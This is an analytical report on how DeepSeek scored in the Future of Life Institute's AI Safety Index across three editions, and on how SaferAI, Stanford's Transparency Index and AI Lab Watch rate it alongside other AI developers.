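The Future of Life Institute describes DeepSeek's legal structure only as "For-profit company". It describes Meta and Mistral the same way, and for Google DeepMind it adds only that the company is part of Google. Google DeepMind still got a C-, so an ordinary corporate structure cannot explain DeepSeek's F.

Anthropic, which got a B, is a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. A trust whose five members have no financial stake in Anthropic can appoint a growing share of the company's board, eventually a majority. Anthropic's stockholders can change this arrangement if a large enough majority of them agrees.

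xAI once had a similar legal status to Anthropic but gave it up in May 2024. It nevertheless continued to describe itself in court as a benefit corporation until at least May 2025. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. Like DeepSeek, xAI got an F for governance.

The other indicators in this domain cover whistleblowing. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a full policy. Anthropic's policy explains which violations employees can report, how to report them and how the company will investigate. It also forbids retaliation. Even the leaders scored at or near zero on some later parts of the process, such as standards for investigations. The institute found no clear whistleblowing channel at DeepSeek. China has no legal framework for protecting whistleblowers, so a company's own policy would matter more there.

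Google DeepMind and Meta received credit for policies they had not fully published. Google's public code of conduct forbids retaliation, and Google DeepMind gave more details in its survey response. Meta said it had a policy available to the people it covers and was writing new rules for reporting AI risks. Meta got a D+ even though reviewers criticised it for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. DeepSeek got an F, although it had no reported cases of retaliation. This difference is defensible if the grade measures protections that employees can rely on, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek treats whistleblowers worse than Meta does.

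### Information sharing

Two of the indicators here concern documents about how a model should behave. A system prompt is the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user types anything. A behaviour specification is a longer account of the values and rules the developer wants the model to follow. These documents let outsiders work out whether a bad answer was a malfunction or what the company intended.

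According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic publishes both its system prompts and a specification of how its models should behave. OpenAI publishes a specification but not its system prompts, while xAI has released some prompts but no specification. DeepSeek, Mistral, Meta and Google DeepMind publish neither. Google DeepMind still got a B- for information sharing, so DeepSeek's D- must reflect more than these two missing documents.

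The five companies that answered the institute's survey took the top five places in the overall table, and the four that didn't, including DeepSeek, took the bottom four. Companies with more safety work to describe have more reason to reply, so this pattern doesn't show that replying raised scores by much. Alibaba did not answer and finished only 0.01 behind Z.ai, which did. xAI failed to reply for the first time since the Index began.

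The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside companies, and that the number of replies "shows that they care". Tegmark has an interest in the survey's success, and a company can care about its reputation without caring much about safety. DeepSeek did not reply, which is similarly hard to interpret, though it did miss a chance to correct or add to the evidence.

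### Practices behind the current harms grade

DeepSeek's D- for current harms partly reflects weak benchmark results, but the domain also covers some of its practices. DeepSeek trains its models on users' conversations by default, as the other eight companies do for at least some of their users. It is one of the few to offer the weights of its best model, which lets customers run the model on their own computers and keep their data private. But the Future of Life Institute found no safeguards in those weights, or in Mistral's, to stop users from training away the model's refusals.

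Military use is another indicator. The institute reports that in 2025 a US official accused DeepSeek of giving China's military and intelligence services help that went beyond access to its open models. The accusation remains unproven. DeepSeek did not respond to questions about military allegations, whereas Alibaba and Z.ai publicly denied the accusations against them. Several Western companies do military work openly, including Mistral, which has contracts with the French, Singaporean and Luxembourg armed forces.

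xAI got an F for current harms, a grade below DeepSeek's. Reviewers criticised it over its Grok chatbot, which people used to produce sexualised images of real people, including children. Researchers estimated that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in less than two weeks, around 23,000 of them depicting children. xAI had more documents on safety than DeepSeek, but they did not prevent this.

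### What the reviewers recommended

The Future of Life Institute published a list of progress highlights and recommendations for each company. DeepSeek had no highlights, and neither did xAI or Mistral. The institute recommended that DeepSeek:

- publish a full safety framework and explain its governance structure
- do its own safety research instead of relying on regulation
- set up a whistleblowing policy and make it public

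It gave Z.ai and Alibaba the same recommendations, word for word. They are a reasonable list of what all three companies lack, but they include little advice specific to DeepSeek. For example, none of them covers how a developer should test a model before releasing weights it cannot recall.

The institute also wrote that DeepSeek's rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment" rather than any safety leadership by the company. It called complete reliance on government guidance "complete passivity" in the face of existential risk. This criticism goes beyond the evidence on DeepSeek. The institute's staff found no public strategy from the company, but they did not report that it had chosen to leave the matter to the government. DeepSeek could have private plans or none.

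### How Meta earned a better grade

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in July 2026, and its recent changes suggest what DeepSeek could do to improve its grade. In April 2026, Meta published a new version of its safety framework, with more detail on how it identifies risks and a new section on loss of control. It also released a long safety report on its Muse Spark model. Meta concluded that, without safeguards, the model posed a high risk of helping people cause chemical or biological harm, and that its safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower".

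Eight outside organisations, including Apollo Research and the biosecurity group SecureBio, contributed to Meta's testing and risk assessment. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta completed its external safety tests before using the model widely inside the company, while OpenAI did not. Meta also answered the survey.

DeepSeek's letter grades for current harms and existential safety match Meta's. If the score-to-letter rule inferred earlier is right, these two domains account for at most about a fifth of Meta's 0.85-point lead. The rest comes from risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and information sharing. DeepSeek could therefore close most of the gap by publishing a safety framework and a whistleblowing policy, reporting serious tests of its models and answering the survey. It would not have to match Anthropic's research or change its legal structure.

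Some of the credit Meta received is questionable. The institute praised its bug bounty for covering catastrophic risks, but according to the evidence the institute gave reviewers, the programme covers only privacy and security flaws. Meta also weakened its framework while adding detail to it. The previous version called for Meta to stop developing a model that reached the "Critical" level of risk, but the new one allows development to continue with safeguards. Meta also replaced a rule against releasing models at the "High" level with permission to release them once safeguards are in place.

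## Did DeepSeek's grades improve, or did the grading change?

Mostly, the grading changed. DeepSeek's overall score rose by 0.65 between July and December 2025, but about 0.40 of that came from domains where the Future of Life Institute recorded no new safety work by the company. By July 2026 the score had fallen by 0.55, to 0.10 above its July 2025 level.

| | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
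|---|---|---|---|
| **Overall** | **0.37 (F)** | **1.02 (D)** | **0.47 (F)** |
| Risk assessment | 0.00 (F) | 1.00 (D) | F |
| Current harms | 0.85 (D-) | 1.67 (D+) | D- |
| Safety frameworks | 0.00 (F) | 0.55 (F) | F |
| Existential safety | 0.00 (F) | 0.00 (F) | F |
| Governance and accountability | 1.35 (D+) | 1.14 (D) | F |
| Information sharing | 0.00 (F) | 1.74 (C-) | D- |
| Place | 7th of 7 | 7th of 8 | 8th of 9 |

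In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed the grade for current harms as a D in its summary table but as a D- beside the score of 0.85. The D- fits the conversion rule inferred earlier.

DeepSeek's rank hardly moved. It came last in July 2025 and second to last in the next two editions, ahead of only a newcomer each time (Alibaba Cloud in December 2025 and Mistral in July 2026). Among the seven companies that appear in all three editions, DeepSeek came last every time.

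### Where the rise came from

A full point in one domain adds 0.17 to the overall score. Information sharing added 0.29 to DeepSeek's score in December 2025, risk assessment 0.17, current harms 0.14 and safety frameworks 0.09. Governance took away 0.04, and existential safety stayed at zero.

In July 2025, every reviewer gave DeepSeek an F (a score of 0.00) in four domains. In December, they all did so in only one. In the other three, at least one reviewer on the December panel gave it a higher grade.

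If the jump in information sharing had been the only change, DeepSeek would have scored 0.66 and received another F instead of a D. Whether the company improved therefore also depends on what happened in risk assessment, current harms and safety frameworks.

### What changed in the method

| | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence closed | 24 June 2025 | 8 November 2025 | 3 June 2026 |
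| Indicators | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Guidance on Chinese regulation | Brief notes | Structured briefing | Briefing kept |
| DeepSeek's flagship model | R1 | R1 | V4 |
| DeepSeek answered the survey | No | No | No |

For its December 2025 scorecard, the Future of Life Institute dropped two tests of how well models withstand attack. One was a UK AI Security Institute red-teaming challenge, in which people tried to make AI agents misbehave, and the other was an evaluation by the technology company Cisco that used automated jailbreaking. Both were one-offs, and the Future of Life Institute said it could not repeat them on newer models. It replaced them with six benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit.

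This swap probably helped DeepSeek. In July the Future of Life Institute had singled the company out for high failure rates under attack, and its first recommendation was to fix an "extreme jailbreak vulnerability" before the next release. On the new set of benchmarks, R1's average was the fourth best of eight, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. One of the six benchmarks still measured attacks on agents, and R1 had the second-worst result on it. But the institute now averaged that result with the other five, whereas it had previously used separate indicators for this weakness. The December recommendations to DeepSeek no longer mentioned jailbreaks.

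Information sharing grew from six indicators to ten. Three of the new ones concern voluntary commitments: the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the pledges from the 2024 Seoul summit, and the institute's own statement on superintelligence. These three probably didn't raise DeepSeek's grade, since the institute was still advising the company to consider signing the European code and to join international voluntary efforts.

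The fourth addition, policy engagement, counted towards information sharing in December. A similar indicator, on lobbying over AI safety rules, had counted towards governance in July. The governance scores changed as one would expect from this move. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which reviewers had marked down for lobbying against regulation, rose by 0.84, 0.80 and 0.43. Anthropic and xAI, which reviewers had praised for supporting it, fell by 0.88 and 0.65. Some of these changes may have other causes. For example, Google DeepMind described its whistleblowing policy in the December survey, having skipped the July survey.

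DeepSeek's governance score fell by 0.21 and Z.ai's by 0.27. Neither had been criticised for lobbying, so both may have lost a relatively favourable indicator when lobbying was moved from governance to information sharing. DeepSeek received credit on the moved indicator for helping to write Chinese safety standards, so part of its gain in information sharing may come from the move.

### Could the new reviewers explain it?

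Sharon Li, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, and Yi Zeng, then at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, joined the panel in December 2025. The six reviewers from July all stayed.

The newcomers alone could not easily have produced the rise. If five people graded information sharing, including both newcomers, and the other three repeated DeepSeek's July F, the newcomers would have had to give it 4.35 each, more than an A+, to bring the average to 1.74. With only three graders, the minimum, they would still have needed to give it 2.61 each, close to a B-. Much more likely, some of the original reviewers also raised their grades, or members who had not graded the domain in July did so in December.

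Yi Zeng's arrival also doesn't explain the whole pattern well, because Zeng was still on the panel in July 2026, when DeepSeek's grade fell back to an F.

### Comparing DeepSeek with the other companies

If the grading had simply become more lenient, every company should have gained. The overall scores show something more selective.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | Change | July 2026 | Change |
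|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | +0.03 | 2.66 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | +0.21 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | +0.32 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | −0.06 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | +0.04 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | +0.50 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
| **DeepSeek** | **0.37** | **1.02** | **+0.65** | **0.47** | **−0.55** |
| Alibaba Cloud | | 0.98 | | 0.87 | −0.11 |
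| Mistral | | | | 0.33 | |

Between July and December 2025, the five Western companies gained 0.11 on average, while Z.ai gained 0.50 and DeepSeek 0.65. Two Chinese companies made the largest gains in the same four and a half months, which suggests a common cause.

The briefing on Chinese regulation is the obvious candidate. In July the Future of Life Institute admitted that its method was "rather Western-centric" and might lower Chinese companies' scores because it rewarded self-governance and public disclosure. For December it expanded its notes on Chinese rules into the summaries described earlier. It said it wanted to reduce bias in the grading, so higher Chinese scores would be the intended result.

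Another possible explanation is that Z.ai and DeepSeek had the two lowest scores in July, and a company with several zeros has more room to rise than to fall. The domain scores are more useful than the overall scores here because, with only two Chinese companies in both editions, the overall scores cannot separate the effect of being Chinese from the effect of starting at the bottom.

| Change, July to December 2025 | DeepSeek | Z.ai | Average of five Western companies |
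|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | +1.00 | +1.15 | +0.74 |
| Current harms | +0.82 | 0.00 | −0.65 |
| Safety frameworks | +0.55 | +0.88 | +0.42 |
| Existential safety | 0.00 | +0.33 | +0.22 |
| Governance and accountability | −0.21 | −0.27 | +0.11 |
| Information sharing | +1.74 | +0.92 | −0.19 |

Western scores also rose in risk assessment and safety frameworks, and DeepSeek did only slightly better than the Western average there. DeepSeek beat that average by 1.47 points in current harms and 1.93 in information sharing. Z.ai's advantage was also largest in these two domains, at 0.65 and 1.11 points.

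One would expect the briefing to matter most in these domains. China has binding rules on labelling AI-generated content, which counts under current harms, and on reporting incidents, which counts under information sharing. According to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers commended Chinese companies on both points in December. A low starting point explains the pattern less well. DeepSeek also started from zero in existential safety but gained nothing there, and it made a large relative gain in current harms without having started from zero.

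The briefing is therefore probably the main reason DeepSeek gained so much more than Western companies. The December grade could still be right, because a legal duty to label content can protect people as well as a voluntary policy can, and the July reviewers may have given that duty too little weight. But DeepSeek had been subject to Chinese law all along, so better information about that law does not mean the company improved.

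### An empty sheet and a higher grade

Risk assessment is the clearest case of a grade that rose without new evidence. In July 2025 the institute's staff found no dangerous-capability tests, uplift trial, outside testing or bug bounty at DeepSeek, and noted that R1's 22-page technical report had nothing on safety evaluations. Every reviewer gave the company an F. In December its grade rose to a D, even though all six indicators were marked "Not Mentioned".

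Alibaba Cloud's sheet was just as empty, and the company also scored 1.00. The two companies both scored 0.55 for safety frameworks and 0.00 for existential safety. Reviewers evidently saw little difference between them and may have been grading their shared circumstances.

Companies with some safety work to show scored only slightly higher than those with none. Meta had a bug bounty for privacy and security flaws and a short account of its own testing. xAI had published benchmark results on biology, chemistry and cyberattacks, and said that outsiders had tested its model. Both scored 1.18, compared with 1.00 for two companies with nothing to show.

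The briefing explains less here than it first appears to. The July sheet already included a note that public AI services in China must pass a government-supervised security assessment, and reviewers still failed DeepSeek. The December briefing was longer and covered draft standards and policy guidance, but it also stated that no binding national rule explicitly addressed the most severe risks, which gave reviewers little reason to be more generous on that point.

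A change in the grading scale may have mattered more. In July the Future of Life Institute asked reviewers how confident they were that a company would detect dangerous capabilities in time, and an F meant there was no credible basis for detecting them. The December scale also covered how well the company controlled serious harm, so a reviewer who thought R1 was too weak to cause any could reasonably have hesitated to give an F, even with nothing recorded on DeepSeek's sheet.

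All seven companies' risk assessment scores rose under the new scale. Anthropic gained 0.68 even though it had run a human uplift trial for the July edition and none for December. Google DeepMind gained 0.88 with the same flagship model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it had disclosed more about its testing by December. Some companies did improve, such as xAI, which had no relevant model card in July but had published one by December. But scores rose at every company, including two whose evidence was missing or thinner than before, which suggests that the grading became easier.

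Reviewers could also have known of safety work at DeepSeek that the institute's staff missed, but that would not explain Alibaba's identical score.

The rise in DeepSeek's safety frameworks score, from 0.00 to 0.55, has a similar problem, because the company had no published framework in either edition. The credit most likely came from China's voluntary standard on AI risk management, which the briefing described. Alibaba, which also had no framework of its own, received the same score.

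### The same model, graded twice

R1 was DeepSeek's flagship model in both 2025 editions. When evidence collection ended in November, R1 was more than nine months old. DeepSeek had released V3.1 eleven weeks earlier and V3.2-Exp almost six weeks earlier. The institute judged most other companies on newer models. For Anthropic, it used a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 dated 29 September, the day DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp.

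The use of R1, an outdated model, makes the rise in DeepSeek's grade for current harms easier to interpret. The Future of Life Institute gave reviewers the same R1 results as in July on HELM Safety, a set of five tests from Stanford University. R1 averaged 0.87 both times, and its score on each test was the same to two decimal places, including 0.47 for resistance to jailbreaks, where 1 is the best possible result. DeepSeek's grade for current harms nevertheless rose from a D- to a D+, while all five Western companies' scores fell.

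The evidence included no new version of the model that could have caused the improvement, so the different attack tests and the credit for labelling are more plausible causes. Changes at other companies may also have made DeepSeek look better by comparison, although reviewers are not supposed to grade companies against one another. In July, Anthropic was the only company that did not train on users' conversations by default. It changed that policy in August, so DeepSeek's practice was no longer worse than the best in the group.

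Readers can learn very little from the December grade about how safe V3.1 or V3.2-Exp was, or how well DeepSeek tested them. V3.2 came out on 1 December, after the institute had stopped collecting evidence. The institute never used any of the three as the flagship, because it had moved on to V4 by the next edition. Grading an old flagship distorts the scores for risk assessment and current harms most, because governance, safety frameworks and existential safety depend mainly on the company's policies and research.

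### What DeepSeek did do

The Future of Life Institute listed one progress highlight for DeepSeek in December 2025. DeepSeek's employees had become more outspoken about the risks of the most advanced AI, and the company had helped set standards for those risks. Reviewers also commended DeepSeek and Alibaba for contributing to national safety standards.

These are real changes, and the Index measures them. One indicator covers whether a company's leaders speak publicly about extreme risks, and another covers its part in making policy. Both belong to information sharing, where DeepSeek gained the most. A company whose staff discuss a risk in public may also find it harder to ignore later.

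But even if DeepSeek's own actions had produced its entire gain in information sharing, that would explain only 0.29 of the rise. Speeches and standards work don't change how R1 performs on a benchmark, and they should not count towards risk assessment, which the institute says is about assessments a company has carried out rather than its commitments.

A comparison with Alibaba gives a rough estimate of how much DeepSeek's outspoken employees raised its score. Alibaba had also contributed to standards and ignored the survey, but the institute did not credit its staff with speaking out. Alibaba scored 1.54 for information sharing, 0.20 less than DeepSeek. If the employees' statements account for that whole difference, they added about 0.03 to DeepSeek's overall score. The comparison is crude because the two companies differ in other ways, but it suggests that most of DeepSeek's credit was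 for things they had in common.

### Why the grade fell again

The fall in DeepSeek's score is harder to break down, because the Future of Life Institute published only letter grades for the domains in July 2026. If a D- covers scores from 0.7 up to 1.0, the drops in current harms and information sharing account for 0.24 to 0.34 of the 0.55 points DeepSeek lost. The other four domains account for the rest, mainly risk assessment and governance, where the company went from a D to an F.

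The institute changed less this time. It added the two indicators on serious incidents and military use, both under current harms. It extended its background notes from European rules to American state laws and asked companies for more detail about their ties to outside testers. It kept the briefing on Chinese regulation, so the fall cannot be the result of dropping it.

Six of the seven reviewers had served in December, and Robert Trager joined them. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT and Jessica Newman of the University of California, Berkeley were no longer listed. If those two had been the most lenient towards companies with blank sheets, their absence would have lowered DeepSeek's scores, but outsiders cannot check whether they were.

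Other Chinese companies shared much of the decline. Alibaba also went from a D to an F in risk assessment, and Z.ai from a D+ to an F. All three received lower grades for governance and information sharing. Reviewers seem to have become less willing to give companies credit for the regulations they operate under. In December the institute described Chinese regulation as a strength that gave companies "stronger baseline accountability" on some indicators. In July 2026 it wrote that the companies' grades reflected the regulatory environment more than any leadership of their own.

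There is a reasonable case for the stricter view. AI models became much more capable in the first half of 2026, and publishing no tests of a powerful model is riskier than publishing no tests of a weak one. Under a fixed standard that includes potential harm, the same lack of published tests can therefore deserve a lower grade. With no evidence to grade, an F for risk assessment also makes more sense than December's D did.

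DeepSeek's lower grade for current harms is the part of its fall that most plausibly reflects something about DeepSeek itself, because its Chinese peers improved. Z.ai went from a D to a C- and Alibaba from a D+ to a C-, while DeepSeek dropped from a D+ to a D-. The Future of Life Institute reported that DeepSeek and Mistral had performed much worse than the other companies on the benchmarks. V4 had replaced R1 by then, so the drop may reflect a real difference between the two models, or between V4 and its newer competitors. The military indicator probably mattered little, since reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic. The lower grade for current harms reduced DeepSeek's overall score by between 0.11 and 0.16.

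DeepSeek had few safety policies or programmes, and nothing in the institute's findings suggests that it dropped any between the two editions.

### July to July

Between the two summer editions, DeepSeek's score barely changed relative to those of the other six companies in both. It rose by 0.10 from July 2025 to July 2026, while theirs rose by 0.07 on average.

Within that small gain, information sharing rose from 0.00 to a D-, while governance fell from 1.35 to an F. Moving the policy indicator from governance to information sharing would push the scores in these directions, so even this change may partly reflect the method. The December D is best read as an outlier, and around 0.4 or 0.5 as DeepSeek's usual score under this Index.

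### Since July 2026

The Future of Life Institute describes the Index as biannual, but at the start of December 2026 it still listed the Summer 2026 edition among its recent projects and showed no later one. DeepSeek may not be in the next edition, since the institute had kept it for only one more edition after the company dropped out of the top ten on Arena.

If DeepSeek does appear, reviewers will have a real change in practice to consider. Concordia AI published its assessment of V4-Pro on 26 November. DeepSeek had agreed the fee in advance, and it did not depend on the results. A fixed fee removes one incentive to please the client, though the institute has previously treated payment by a developer as limiting a tester's independence. DeepSeek may also get less credit because the Index looks for outside testing before a model's release, and this assessment appeared more than three months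 after V4-Pro's full release.

Even a full extra point for risk assessment would raise DeepSeek's overall July 2026 score only from 0.47 to 0.64, which is still an F.

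## What do SaferAI and other scorecards say about DeepSeek?

DeepSeek has no score from SaferAI, because SaferAI rates published safety frameworks and DeepSeek has not published one. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave DeepSeek 32 points out of 100, close to the scores of OpenAI and Meta. AI Lab Watch (2025) gave it 1%, the lowest score of seven companies.

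SaferAI's newest scores come from a 2025 study by its staff, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues), which rated twelve companies. Five of them appear below.

| Company | SaferAI, newest scores | Transparency Index, December 2025 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 46 | 27% | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35 | 17% | 2.28 |
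| Google DeepMind | 20% | 41 | 21% | 2.01 |
| Meta | 21% | 31 | 5% | 1.32 |
| xAI | 16% | 14 | 3% | 0.65 |
| **DeepSeek** | **No score** | **32** | **1%** | **0.47** |
| Alibaba | No score | 26 | No score | 0.87 |
| Mistral | No score | 18 | No score | 0.33 |

Each column has its own scale, so the order of the companies within a column is more informative than comparing numbers across columns. DeepSeek ranks near the bottom of the two safety scorecards that rate it, but in the middle of the transparency scorecard.

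### How SaferAI scores a framework

SaferAI scores the text of a framework on 65 criteria, which it adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria are grouped into four dimensions, which are risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Within each dimension, SaferAI gives more weight to the criteria it considers more important, but it counts the four dimensions equally. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% on the four dimensions, for an average of 34%.

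A framework can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. A score of 0 means the framework doesn't mention the subject, 50% means it covers the subject reasonably well but with important gaps, and 100% means nobody could expect better. Firm promises ("we will") score higher than vague ones ("we may consider"). SaferAI reasons that outsiders can hold a company only to a promise that specifies what it will do.

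One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two others then checked that the scoring was consistent across companies. Stelling and colleagues published the reasons for all 780 scores (65 criteria for each of twelve companies), with quotations from the frameworks and suggestions for improvement. This makes SaferAI's scores much easier to check than those in the AI Safety Index.

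### A worked example

Criterion 2.1.1.1 concerns risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company is willing to accept. To score well, a company must clearly state its tolerance for every type of risk its framework covers. It could express this as money lost for cyberattacks and number of deaths for biological weapons, or describe a scenario in words.

On SaferAI's scale, a company that writes only that it will not release a model that poses "severe" risks would probably earn 10% or 25%, because a reader can't tell how much harm counts as severe. It would earn a much higher score if it wrote that it will not release a model that could realistically help someone kill more than 50 people with a pathogen, and was equally specific about its other risks, because an outsider could then compare the release decision with the stated limit. A framework that never mentions such limits gets 0%.

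Most real frameworks are fairly vague. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerances, often because they used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without explaining how to measure them.

A high score doesn't prove that a policy is good. SaferAI checks whether a framework contains a commitment, so a company could get credit for a threshold that is far too high. It could also break its promises. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results.

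### SaferAI's results

No company scored better than "weak" in the ratings SaferAI released in July 2025. Even Anthropic was far from having strong risk management, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). SaferAI revised its study in 2026, but the scores of the best-known companies hardly changed.

| Company | July 2025 | Newest score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | 34% |
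| OpenAI | 33% | 33% |
| Meta | 22% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 20% |
| xAI | 18% | 16% |

The study also covers the Emirati company G42 (24%), Microsoft and Amazon (18% each), NVIDIA (16%), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%). G42 ranks third, but SaferAI discloses that it has a conflict of interest because it helped write G42's framework.

The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. Stelling and colleagues chose an ideal that AI companies have not yet reached, and they acknowledge that other industries had decades to develop their practices. But they also calculated that a company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. Companies could therefore do much better by adopting commitments that others have already made.

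Companies could improve most in governance by copying one another's commitments. A company that adopted the best existing ones would score 75%, while the median score is 20%. Only Anthropic described in any detail an executive role for managing risk, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

SaferAI's ranking also depends on its focus on promises. Meta finished a point ahead of Google DeepMind, although Google DeepMind does better on the other safety scorecards. Meta's framework describes specific ways its models could contribute to a catastrophe, such as an automated attack on a well-defended company network, and includes more detailed plans for monitoring models after release. Google DeepMind left itself more discretion, with phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

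Even the newest scores are partly out of date. SaferAI rated version 2.2 of Anthropic's main policy, from May 2025, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. The newer version has detailed sections on risk reports and outside review, which could raise Anthropic's score. It also has an appendix on commitments that relate to competitors, which might lower it. SaferAI has criticised companies for measuring their risk against what competitors do, since this could allow the whole industry to lower its standards together.

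### Why DeepSeek has no SaferAI score

SaferAI rated the twelve companies that promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish a safety framework and then did so. Stelling and colleagues note that DeepSeek neither signed those commitments nor published a framework. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, lists the same twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* as the only developers with published frameworks.

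SaferAI did not include DeepSeek in its first ratings, in October 2024, three months before the release of R1. The method it used then could have included DeepSeek, since it considered all public documents, including research papers and system cards. SaferAI graded companies out of five and counted anything above four as strong, according to *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, its account of the project. xAI performed worst, Chow reports in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*.

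SaferAI later limited its ratings to frameworks because they are lasting commitments, whereas a research paper might describe something a company did once. It also wanted to avoid favouring large companies that publish a lot. These are good reasons, but DeepSeek now can't receive a score for its technical papers and policy pages, however much information about risk they contain.

SaferAI's criteria apply to DeepSeek indirectly. SaferAI devised the four indicators for safety frameworks in the AI Safety Index, where DeepSeek got an F. The Index's own reviewers gave that grade, so it is not SaferAI's rating of the company.

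The reviewers can also be more generous than SaferAI's scale allows. DeepSeek's score of 0.55 for safety frameworks in December 2025 probably included some credit for China's voluntary standards, whereas SaferAI's researchers score only what a company has written in its own framework.

### A missing rating is different from a zero

SaferAI did not rate DeepSeek because its researchers had no framework from the company to read. A zero on a SaferAI criterion means that the researchers read a company's framework and found nothing on that subject. If SaferAI had applied its scale to DeepSeek anyway, the company would have scored 0% on every criterion, leaving it eight points behind Cohere. That score would fairly describe what DeepSeek has promised in public, but it would not measure how the company manages risk internally.

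Leaving out companies like DeepSeek makes the industry look better than it is. Stelling and colleagues name eight companies without frameworks: DeepSeek, Alibaba, and six that signed the Seoul commitments but had not published a framework. Counting all eight as zeros would lower the median score from 18% to 10.5%.

Ranking only companies that have published a framework could also discourage companies that care mainly about their reputation from publishing one. Cohere published a framework and ranked last, while DeepSeek published none and doesn't appear in the ranking. The AI Safety Index avoids this problem by grading companies whether or not they have a framework.

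The six companies that signed at Seoul, including Mistral and Z.ai, broke a promise that DeepSeek never made. This counts in DeepSeek's favour when judging whether companies keep their word, but it doesn't help outsiders know when DeepSeek would hold back a dangerous model.

Magic and Naver are not among the leading developers of advanced AI, yet both have published a framework, so size is not a convincing excuse for having none. Their frameworks scored only 11% and 10%, but even a thin first attempt would give outsiders something to criticise and compare with later versions.

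### What Stanford's Transparency Index measures

For the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT scored 13 companies' disclosures about their main models on 100 indicators worth one point each. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company monitors that use.

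A company can earn a point by disclosing something unflattering, which a rating of its actual practices would score very differently. For one indicator, a developer gets the point if it explains how outside researchers can get free credits to use its model, or if it states that it offers none. Another indicator covers the pay and working conditions of people who produce training data, and a company can earn that point by admitting that it doesn't know.

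Wan and colleagues found that the average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024. They had changed the indicators and made several stricter, so the drop is not entirely due to companies becoming more secretive. IBM scored 95, far more than any company in the AI Safety Index.

DeepSeek came eighth with 32 points, 14 behind Anthropic but only three behind OpenAI. It finished one point ahead of Meta, 14 ahead of Mistral and 18 ahead of xAI. Its score was 91% of OpenAI's, compared with 44% in the December 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index.

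These scores, too, describe older models. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) bases its scores on R1 for DeepSeek, o3 for OpenAI, Claude 4 for Anthropic, Llama 4 for Meta, Grok 3 for xAI and Mistral Medium 3 for Mistral. DeepSeek's score may have changed with V4, since a new model needs its own disclosures.

### Where DeepSeek's points come from

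The *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) gives a score and a reason for each indicator. DeepSeek did best on the technical details of how it built R1.

| Subject | DeepSeek's points | Points available |
|---|---|---|
| How it obtained training data | 2 | 12 |
| How it processed the data | 2 | 3 |
| Size and content of the data | 1 | 5 |
| Computing power, energy and environmental impact | 4 | 9 |
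| Training methods and code | 2 | 3 |
| Staff organisation and total cost | 0 | 2 |
| The model's size, design and origins | 3 | 4 |
| Access to the model | 2 | 4 |
| Capabilities | 2 | 4 |
| Everything else, including risks, safeguards, release and use | 14 | 54 |

DeepSeek got 39% of the points in the first nine rows and 26% in the last row, which contains most of the safety-related indicators.

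DeepSeek disclosed a lot about the computing power it used. It trained V3, the model it built R1 on, with 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, and used 512 of the same chips for R1 itself. The whole process took about 67 days and 2.8 million chip-hours on DeepSeek's own cluster. The company earned points for disclosing the hardware, the duration and the provider.

The researchers applied their rules strictly. DeepSeek got no point for total computation because it had not stated the number, even though outsiders can estimate it from the chip-hours. It also got nothing for its reported training costs of $5.576 million for V3 and $294,000 for R1, because these covered only chip rental. The indicator requires the full cost of building the model, including staff and data.

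Training data was a much bigger weakness. DeepSeek said it had used web pages and e-books for V3's main training, but it did not list its largest public datasets or the companies that licensed data to it. It also did not name its web crawler, the software that collects pages from the internet, or explain how website owners could block it. DeepSeek disclosed nothing about energy use, carbon emissions or water use.

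DeepSeek earned a point for listing the risks it considers, which include false answers, privacy, copyright, data security, harmful content and discrimination. The list omits biological weapons and loss of control, the kinds of risk that matter most in the AI Safety Index and in SaferAI's work. A company can therefore get full credit for transparency about risk while getting almost none for managing the most severe risks.

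### Why DeepSeek is closer to Western companies here

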